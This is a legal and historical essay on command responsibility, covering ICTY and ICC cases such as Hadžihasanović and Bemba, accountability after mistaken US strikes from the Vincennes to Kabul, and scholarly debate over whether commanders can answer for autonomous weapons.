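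Treating the offence as a failure of duty brings it close to military discipline. In the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), the appeal judges described command responsibility as the most effective way for international criminal law to enforce responsible command. If the offence is a failure of duty, a court judges the commander by his neglect, as a court-martial would, and a fairly short sentence can be appropriate even when his soldiers committed murder. This approach also seems fairer to a commander who was merely careless, because a soldier must normally intend to kill to be convicted of murder, and it would be odd to convict his colonel of the same murder for failing to inspect a prison.

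The other reading offers victims more because it holds the commander responsible for the killing itself, so the gravity of the killing weighs heavily in his sentence. That makes sense for a commander like Mucić, who knew what his guards were doing and let them continue. A bereaved family may reasonably feel that a verdict of poor supervision misdescribes what he did.

The prison sentences in the Hadžihasanović case fit the first reading better. IWPR's *Command Responsibility Convictions* records that prosecutors had asked for 20 years for Hadžihasanović and 10 for Kubura. The trial judges imposed five years and two and a half, reasoning that someone convicted only as a superior need not be sentenced on the same scale as people who take part in crimes. Kubura was free less than a month later. In 2008 the appeal judges reduced the sentences to three and a half years and two years, and Hadžihasanović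 left custody the next day because he had already served his time.

By then the appeal judges had reversed both of his convictions relating to murder. He remained convicted only over the cruel treatment of prisoners at a music school in Zenica. An Associated Press report in the Sun Journal (2006) describes prisoners running a gauntlet of soldiers who hit them with shovel handles. Soldiers also ordered one man to beat his mentally disabled son, and beat the father when he refused. Three and a half years is a defensible sentence for a general who did not properly investigate reports of abuse, but it is very light given what the prisoners suffered.

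The dispute also affects commanders who take over a unit after a crime. In 2003 the appeal judges held that prosecutors could not charge a superior over crimes committed before he took command (IRMCT, *Successor liability*). In his *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued that they could if the new commander knew or had reason to know of the crimes. His position is easier to defend if the offence is a failure of duty, since a new commander who ignores murderers in his unit has neglected his duty. It is harder to defend if the offence is a share in the crime, since a commander can hardly have joined in a murder that was over before he arrived. Under the majority's rule, if the old commander leaves before he has any reason to know of a crime, it may be that neither he nor his successor is liable for failing to punish it.

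### The conviction and acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a Congolese rebel force. In 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup, but he stayed mainly in Congo himself. He was charged over killings, rapes and looting by those troops in 2002 and 2003 (International Justice Monitor, 2018).

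On 21 March 2016, three ICC judges unanimously convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba as a military commander. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*, they found him responsible for murder and rape, both as war crimes and as crimes against humanity, and for pillage as a war crime. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that he actually knew of the crimes, so the case did not test the difference between "should have known" and the ICTY's standard.

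Bemba's measures were the main point of dispute. He had warned his troops against misconduct, set up inquiries and had several soldiers court-martialled for looting. The trial judges considered these steps inadequate and thought he had taken them largely to protect his movement's reputation.

On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. According to the ICC's summary (2018), the majority found that the trial judges had wrongly convicted him of some specific acts outside the charges and had misjudged both his motives and the measures available to him. The majority thought the trial judges had not fully appreciated how hard it was for a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country to investigate and prosecute crimes there.

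The majority also objected that the trial judges had faulted Bemba's measures for limits in their "mandate, execution, and/or results". In a passage reprinted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), they reasoned that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work, so shortfalls in how others carry out a measure are not enough to condemn him. This reasoning protects honest inquiries from interference, but it should not help a commander who gives an inquiry a mandate too narrow to find anything.

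Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański dissented and would have upheld Bemba's conviction. According to a comment on the ICC Forum, they objected that the majority focused on the measures he took and paid too little attention to their limits. They also thought the majority deferred too little to the trial judges' findings of fact. The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) reports that the majority had asked whether those findings were "clear and unassailable" in both evidence and reasoning.

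Outside critics focused on the standard of conduct. In the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, one contributor argues that article 28's requirement of "all necessary and reasonable measures" should mean high expectations, and that the majority set a low standard. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* disputes the claim that the trial judges' view of Bemba's motives tainted their whole assessment. It adds that motives can help show whether a measure was reasonable.

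The critics have the better argument about distance, because Bemba chose to send troops abroad and a commander who makes that choice can plan for the difficulty of supervising them. The majority's stronger argument was that judges must identify what he could realistically have done. The acquittal also ended any prospect of court-ordered reparations in this case for the victims, more than 5,000 of whom had taken part in the proceedings.

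It also left a dispute about causation unresolved. Article 28 makes a commander responsible for crimes committed "as a result of" his failure to exercise control properly. The judges in the Čelebići case had found no separate requirement of causation in the earlier law, because a commander who first learns of a murder the day after it happened cannot have caused it by failing to punish the murderer.

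The judges who convicted Bemba required a link between his failure and the crimes. They held that it clearly existed if the crimes would not have happened as they did had he exercised control properly. The appeal majority acquitted him without settling whether such a link was required, and the appeal judges disagreed about this in their separate opinions. A strict causal requirement suits the view that a commander shares in the crime, because that view implies he contributed to it. But such a requirement makes it hard to convict a commander who only failed to report a past crime, even though article 28 expressly requires him to submit such matters to the authorities. A court could respond by treating impunity as a cause of later crimes, a connection the ICTY thought likely. This would still not link the commander's failure to the first crime, which had already happened.

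### A human subordinate and a chance to act

Every version of the doctrine requires a crime committed by someone other than the commander. In the Čelebići case, prosecutors charged Delić as a superior over rapes and abuse with an electrical device, but he was the only person they accused of carrying them out. The judges observed that no subordinate had committed acts for which he could be held responsible as a superior. The tribunal put this requirement first in its 2013 Prlić judgment, which is excerpted in a digest by the Case Matrix Network.

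Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, describe command responsibility as resting on a relationship between humans and see no difficulty in applying it when soldiers use an autonomous cyber weapon to commit a war crime. They also make the much more contentious argument that the weapon itself can count as a subordinate.

The commander must also have had a chance to act. An officer can confine, remove or report a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon, as Mucić could with his guards. But if the soldier had no criminal intent, a court may never consider what the officer knew or did.

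## What happened after automated weapons and mistaken strikes killed the wrong people, 1988–2021

In five mistaken attacks between 1988 and 2021, American forces killed 345 people, among them airline passengers, allied airmen, hospital patients and children. No court tried anyone for those deaths. Military and civilian superiors decided what happened to the people responsible, so the attacks are a good test of the claim that discipline can hold people to account where criminal law does not. The test may even favor the claim, because publicity gave the armed forces strong reasons to investigate properly.

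### The cruiser Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once but leaves people to identify them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the data in Aegis were accurate but the crew misread them. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. One sailor left his query pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left it, probably picked up the code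 of a military aircraft on the ground, and reported an F-14 fighter. A second sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that the second sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer coordinating air defence passed that sailor's reports to Rogers without checking the display in front of him, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

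Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. But he judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him and recommended no action against anyone. His superior, General George Crist, sent the air-defence officer a non-punitive letter of censure for passing on information he had not checked. Such a letter is private and stays out of an officer's record. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed even this, partly because the publicity meant the letter could not stay private. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, said that after so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter", and he had Crist's letter withdrawn.

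Carlucci approved the investigation's results within seven weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that he also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Crowe was not a detached reviewer, because he had given the public its first account of the shootdown. He had said that the airliner was diving, flying at the speed of a warplane and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points. In his review, Crowe held Iran principally responsible for the shootdown because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. Four years later, he acknowledged on television that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters at the time. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to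 the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

### How Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded skies where it is far easier to mistake one object for another.

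During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles and, by mistake, at two friendly aircraft. The aircraft made up 18% of engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still considered the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the Iraqi missiles harmed coalition forces. It also counted 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate system makes dangerous mistakes. If Patriot had misread one in 10,000 of those flights as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

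On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer compared its flight path with the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the profile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to use, so a descending jet fitted it.

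The battery then queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown that the object was a friendly jet.

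The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the law professor Laura Dickinson (2018) notes that this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch, and someone did. The missile killed both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

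Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready. The interceptor searched for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

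The official account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire. He explains the mechanism in more detail, and his account seems more reliable. If he is right, the weapon killed a pilot without anyone intending a launch, even though trained people supervised it throughout.

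The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined no one. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight. The recommendation was apparently not followed, since Central Command announced in December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown, that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the crews responsible.

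There was a stronger case for blaming people higher in the chain of command. Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had instead reduced crews' experience and training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. The only penalty that investigators are known to have proposed was for an officer who had to work with the results of these decisions.

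After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own. The Army later added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar errors still occurred in tests. The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy published its findings a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some systemic.

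### Kunduz and Kabul

People chose the targets in the two Afghan strikes, but the errors resembled those in the Gulf and Iraq. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, killing 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers.

The crew was looking for a building held by insurgents. It had taken off early, without the list of protected sites, and senior commanders could not watch because a video link had failed. Insurgent fire then misaligned the targeting system. Soldiers on the ground confirmed the target although they could not see it. Officers at headquarters had the protected list and the hospital's coordinates, but nobody noticed that they matched. Hospital staff contacted the US military during the attack, but the attack did not stop immediately.

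General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed another general to investigate and later approved most of his report. The ground commander had authorised the strike in self-defence. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reports that investigators called the strike "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist". They found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. In April 2016, General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, announced penalties for 16 people. He said the military had suspended 12 or removed them from command and had reprimanded the other four (*US general*, JusticeInfo, 2016). None faced a court-martial, and the Pentagon refused calls for an independent inquiry (RFE/RL, 2016). The United States offered families $6,000 for each person killed.

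On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Drone operators followed the white Toyota Ahmadi was driving for about eight hours, believing he was preparing another bombing. He had been loading water containers. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

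Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking. He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence, and left any discipline to commanders. The Pentagon asked two generals for advice, and both recommended no discipline. One of them, General Kenneth McKenzie, headed Central Command, whose forces had carried out the strike. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December 2021. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's aid group, called the decision shocking.

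### When the dead were the Navy's own sailors

Two collisions in 2017 had a very different aftermath. The destroyer *Fitzgerald* hit a container ship off Japan in June, and seven sailors died. Two months later the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died.

The *McCain* collision resembles the Patriot shootdowns. The ship had touch-screen controls, and the crew accidentally transferred steering from one console to another while trying to divide the work. They thought they had lost steering. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, blamed the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The Navy then decided to bring back physical throttles.

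The Navy removed the captains of the *Fitzgerald* and the *McCain* and several of their superiors, including Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the Seventh Fleet. It charged both captains with negligent homicide but later dropped those charges. The *McCain*'s captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at a court-martial, lost $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. A junior officer from the *Fitzgerald* also pleaded guilty to dereliction. After the Navy dismissed the remaining charges against the *Fitzgerald*'s captain, its civilian secretary issued him a letter of censure.

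| Case | Deaths | Main causes found | Who investigated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | Crew misread accurate data under stress | A rear admiral from Central Command | None; Carlucci had one private letter withdrawn |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Broad missile profile, failed identification, training to trust the system | US military; Royal Air Force board | None |
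| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | False missile track and automatic mode, according to Hawley; crews' misidentification, according to Central Command | Central Command; Army board | None announced; Army board recommended one reprimand |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Human errors, equipment failures, confusion over the rules | A general appointed by the commander in Afghanistan | 16 people, with suspensions, removals from command and reprimands |
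| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias, poor communication | Air Force inspector general | None |
| *Fitzgerald*, 2017 | 7 | Poor watchkeeping, training and oversight | Navy; National Transportation Safety Board | Captain and superiors removed; one junior officer convicted of dereliction |
| *McCain*, 2017 | 10 | Confusion over steering controls, poor training and oversight | Navy; National Transportation Safety Board | Captain and superiors removed; captain and a chief petty officer convicted of dereliction |

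Only the collisions led to courts-martial. The difference between peace and war probably explains this better than whether armed forces lost their own people, since nobody was punished in the Patriot cases, where the dead were American and British airmen. A captain crossing a shipping lane has no enemy to fear and usually has time to call for help, and navies have very old rules about who answers for a collision. Superiors give much more latitude to someone who believes he is under attack. That is reasonable, but autonomous weapons are mostly for use in combat, so mistakes with them will probably be treated leniently.

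Punishment was also inconsistent among combat cases. Many small errors led to 16 penalties after the Kunduz strike but none after the Kabul strike. Different legal findings explain part of this, since Said found no violation of the law in the Kabul case. But commanders may also punish carelessness that breaks no international rule, and the generals in the Kabul case chose not to.

### Separate investigations for safety and for blame

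After an accident, often only the operator can explain what he thought the weapon was doing. An officer who forgot that his battery was in automatic mode may end his career by admitting it. If he keeps quiet, the Army may never learn that its displays make the mode easy to forget, and another crew may make the same mistake. Armed forces therefore often investigate the same accident twice, once to prevent a recurrence and once to decide on discipline.

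The U.S. Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) provides for separate safety and legal investigations of friendly-fire incidents. The safety investigation looks for causes and has rules on promising witnesses confidentiality and keeping privileged information out of court. The legal investigation gathers evidence that superiors can use for discipline. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), an instruction on aircraft accidents, witnesses in a legal investigation may have to testify under oath, and their statements can generally be used against them. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* traces the separation to the Pentagon's conclusion that accident investigations save lives and equipment. The Pentagon therefore reserved safety reports for preventing accidents and barred their use for discipline or public release.

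Britain makes a similar distinction. After a military training aircraft and a civilian glider collided, a minister told Parliament that a service inquiry "does not seek to apportion blame" (Hansard, 2010). The British board on the Tornado listed causes and recommendations but proposed no penalties.

Bereaved families may see the legal report, which relies on witnesses who knew that their words could be used against them, but not the franker statements given confidentially to safety investigators. Claims of military secrecy can also keep reports from families. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued for the accident report, but the US Supreme Court let the government withhold it in 1953. When the Air Force declassified the report decades later, it described maintenance failures but no secret equipment. The 2011 rules require the services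 to tell families when safety and legal investigations begin and whether reports exist, but only if the dead person belonged to the Defense Department, so Afghan and Iranian families have no such right under them.

A thorough search for causes can also make punishment look unfair. Once investigators have listed a misleading display, a missing code, short training and a one-minute deadline, the operator seems to bear little blame. This is often a sound reason to spare the operator, but not to stop there, because other people bought the display and shortened the training. After the 2017 collisions, the Navy traced the causes as far up as a fleet commander. In the Patriot cases, the Army changed its procedures, but the public record shows no penalty for the decisions that had made those changes necessary.

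Candour alone is not enough to prevent the next accident. The Army had Hawley's warning 11 years before the shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that this had never produced enough support for a proper repair. Officers would have had more reason to read such reports if they had expected to answer for ignoring them, and discipline could help safety considerably if superiors used it to enforce that duty.

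### Dickinson's case for administrative accountability

Dickinson argues that debates about autonomous weapons pay too much attention to criminal trials and too little to administrative accountability, by which she means inquiries, penalties and reforms carried out by the armed forces or the wider government. These range from a commander's reprimand or non-judicial punishment of one officer to a civilian panel's advice on new software. She borrows a set of questions from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw: who must answer, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard and with what consequences. An administrative inquiry can examine whether a whole organisation trained its crews badly, whereas a criminal court usually considers whether one person intended or recklessly risked a crime.

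The greatest strength of administrative inquiries is that they do not require a crime. Dickinson points out that nobody in the Patriot cases meant to break the law, so criminal courts had little basis for convicting anyone. She is also sceptical about compensation claims. These require less proof of fault, but few international courts can hear them, and governments often have immunity in their own courts. Administrative inquiries already exist in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

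Dickinson thinks international law probably requires something of the kind. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to suppress all breaches, not just war crimes, and the official commentary mentions administrative measures as one way to do so. She adds that regular inquiries can create a group of experts inside the government who take the law seriously and spread that attitude.

Such inquiries can also be fast, but their length varies widely. The *Vincennes* inquiry took less than two months, while the official findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months. Penalties can come well before reforms. After Kunduz, Defense Secretary Ashton Carter ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training and command systems. Dickinson thinks critics of the light penalties overlooked these reviews. She also credits the Defense Science Board's work on Patriot with significant reforms. Hawley, who knew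 the system closely, still saw similar errors in later tests, which suggests the reforms had more modest success.

Dickinson concedes that the results depend heavily on the people in charge, who may lack independence and often work in secret. The military law expert Eugene Fidell criticised the closed Kunduz investigation for this reason. He wanted a court of inquiry, a formal military hearing that could have been partly public, and suggested moving the decision to prosecute outside the chain of command. Dickinson proposes a Pentagon directive specifying which incidents with autonomous weapons call for individual penalties and which call for civilian or military reviews. Officers would then know beforehand what they had to answer for.

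Dickinson's case is weakest on victims. She writes that administrative bodies could answer to the people harmed as well as to the public, but none of the American inquiries into these five attacks gave victims' families a formal role in deciding what followed. They could not question witnesses or appeal a decision to punish nobody. Payments came as gestures of condolence or through an agreement between governments. The penalties were also light for the number of dead. Dickinson is right that such penalties have significant consequences for those who receive them, but to a family in Kunduz they may look like an internal matter of the US military.

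### The reply that an honest mistake is not a crime

Votel defended the absence of prosecutions after Kunduz by arguing that the crew did not know it was firing at a hospital. In The Washington Times (2016) he said the attack was outside "the realm of a war crime" because it was unintentional. Many officers would agree, because soldiers have to decide quickly on poor information, and a force that prosecuted every fatal error would soon have commanders who were afraid to make decisions.

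In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes making such an error himself. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long battle in the Afghan mountains. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting a machine decide whom to kill in close combat. He acted as command accountability requires, and prosecuting him would have added little to it.

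Votel's statement of the law was nevertheless too broad. Recklessness can be enough for a war crime, so an attacker who realises that a building may well be a hospital and fires anyway can be guilty even if he hoped it was not. PBS reports that Meinie Nicolai, the president of Doctors Without Borders, disputed Votel's reasoning. Investigators found that the threat at Kunduz did not exist. This does not prove that the ground commander was reckless, since he may sincerely have believed in the threat, but it raises the question of what he knew when he authorised the strike. A public trial might have answered that question in his favour. The charity had asked for an independent investigation of it, but the only people who investigated worked for the armed forces that had carried out the attack.

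## Whether command responsibility can cover a weapon that selects targets, 2004–2026

If an autonomous weapon had selected the hospital in Kunduz as a target, possibly no one, including the ground commander, would have known anything about the building. Lawyers often propose command responsibility as the way to convict someone in such a case, but critics doubt that this or any other rule of criminal law can produce a conviction.

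### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in general in 2004. He reasoned that people usually answer for a machine because they control it, but a machine that changes its behaviour through experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in 2007. He imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly surrendering, perhaps because its software has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch found obstacles to both criminal trials and civil suits over such killings, and used them to argue for a ban.

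The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A court may fairly punish someone for a killing only if that person intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill unlawfully when no programmer, operator or commander meets that condition.
3. Punishing the weapon is pointless, because a machine cannot suffer or feel guilt.
4. In those cases, therefore, there is nobody whom a court may fairly punish.

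Sparrow went further and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because he thought armies fight justly only if someone is accountable for wrongful deaths.

The programmer seems to escape responsibility because his work is so far from the killing. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that different teams and companies may build parts of one system at different times, which makes it hard to trace a fault to one person. Even if investigators identify him, he is liable under the Rome Statute for helping with a crime only if he acted for the purpose of facilitating it. A war crime must also be linked to an armed conflict, and he may have written the code in peacetime. If he told the army about the weapon's weaknesses, he can also argue that the army chose to use it anyway.

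The operator launched the weapon as ordered and may never have seen the target. Justice in Conflict lists three ways the weapon's behaviour could then surprise him: the software has learned something new, misread its sensors, or broken down. The commander's order to attack tanks was lawful, and the operator did not commit a crime either, so there seems to be no crime for which the commander could be held liable under command responsibility.

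In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that soldiers and commanders have always shared moral responsibility for killing. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman blames them for this without excusing Green, and would likewise blame a commander who used a weapon that plainly could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

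This answer works well for a weapon with known faults, but less well for one that gave no warning. Moral blame is also easier to establish than criminal guilt. Any charge of command responsibility against Green's superiors would have depended on Green having committed murder.

### The weapon as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias would close the accountability gap by treating the weapon as the subordinate. They focus on autonomous cyber weapons, such as a program that moves through enemy networks and chooses which ones to attack. They argue that soldiers and weapons both work within an organised system of command and make decisions within limits that a commander sets. The commander controls soldiers through personal contact and institutions, and software through technical means.

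On this view, effective control depends largely on the weapon's design. A commander has it if he can watch the weapon in real time, change its instructions and shut it down. He may lack it if the weapon acts too quickly or sends back more data than he can read. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. The site had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once inside. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander has no effective control if the weapon pursues a goal outside his framework. He would then be in a similar position to Hadžihasanović, whose corps could not make the El Mujahedin detachment obey.

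They would also treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander, but only in exceptional cases, when the programmer decided how the weapon would behave in each situation and the officer relied on those decisions without question. Manufacturers and more junior programmers would not qualify.

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, published in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, Spadaro (2023) replied that effective control means control over people. The judges who convicted Bemba had listed signs of such control, including the power to promote and discipline members of the force and to represent its ideology. These powers make no sense when applied to a machine. A commander can withdraw or replace an autonomous weapon, but he can do the same with a howitzer, which nobody calls his subordinate. He also cannot train a weapon as he trains soldiers, by relying on their common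 sense and basic morality, or deter it with the threat of punishment.

Spadaro mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. People may well start to talk about such weapons as if they were comrades. But the law places its duties on people, and the US military's law-of-war manual states that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation.

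Spadaro has the better reading of the existing rule. The proposal is also least needed in the cases where it works best, because a commander who watches every target appear on a screen and can stop each attack has effective control but probably also knows enough for prosecutors to charge him with the attack itself. If he can't follow or stop the weapon, prosecutors have more need of command responsibility but can't show effective control.

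### Whether a machine can commit a crime

Even if the weapon counted as a subordinate, prosecutors would still have to show that it committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias describe two ways to do this. The first is to argue that a weapon might have the required mental element, because it can detect a circumstance and its code may predict with near certainty that an attack will destroy the target. They prefer a simpler solution, in which the prohibited act is enough. If the weapon attacks a civilian network, the commander is responsible for failing to prevent it, whether or not the weapon had the mental element.

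They point out that a commander must act before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet prove a soldier's intent. He can also be liable without knowing which soldier committed the crime. If a soldier kills civilians while too mentally impaired to be guilty, his commander may still be liable for letting it happen. They suggest that a weapon is in a similar position to that soldier.

Spadaro answers that the law excuses an impaired soldier as an exception, whereas no machine can ever form a guilty mind. She would keep the rule that the subordinate must commit, or be about to commit, a crime in all its elements. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, had similarly argued in *War Torts* (2016) that if a violation becomes a war crime only when someone acts wilfully, autonomous weapons can't yet commit war crimes.

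Relying on the act alone could also make a captain a war criminal when a machine mistakes a school bus for an armoured carrier and destroys it. If a gunner honestly made the same mistake, there would be no war crime for the captain to answer for. Holding the captain responsible for the machine's mistake might be a good rule for dangerous machines, but it would be new.

The two sides also disagree about what preventing or punishing the crime would mean. To prevent it, Buchan and Tsagourias would have a commander check that others have tested the weapon, limit where and when it operates, load a list of protected targets and install safer software when it becomes available. He may even have to warn the enemy about a weapon that is loose in a closed enemy network where he can't reach it. They would extend these duties to an officer who inherits a faulty weapon, although international courts have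 refused to make successors liable for earlier crimes.

Punishment is harder to apply to a weapon, because a commander can't discipline it or send it to a court. The law defines effective control partly as the ability to do those things, so Spadaro infers that the commander lacks effective control over the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the word "repress" in article 28 of the Rome Statute, which the judges who convicted Bemba took to mean, among other things, to restrain or hold back. A commander does that when he corrects the software or withdraws the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias are right that this would protect civilians from later attacks, and it may be the more useful response for people who mainly want safer weapons, but it wouldn't satisfy a family that wants someone to answer for a death.

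### The commander as the attacker

The alternative is to treat the person who uses the weapon as the attacker, which requires no subordinate. An officer who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is guilty of attacking them, just as if he had fired a rifle at them.

Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, supports this with a doctrine that lawyers developed for people who kill through organisations. An Israeli court found that Adolf Eichmann had driven the Nazi machine and was not a mere cog in it. The German jurist Claus Roxin drew on the case to argue that someone who controls a crime through others can be its principal perpetrator. An older rule required the person being used to be innocent, such as a child or someone who had been deceived. International law has dropped that condition, so Ohlin thinks the commander is responsible whether or not a very advanced weapon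 is a moral agent, and a court need not decide that question.

For present weapons, Ohlin cites the simpler view of the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who treats an autonomous weapon as an instrument like any other. Sassòli thinks holding its commander accountable is as fair as doing so for an officer who tells a pilot to bomb a headquarters that turns out to be a kindergarten. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows the limit of the approach, because that officer is guilty of a war crime only if he had the required mental element, and different laws set that requirement at different levels.

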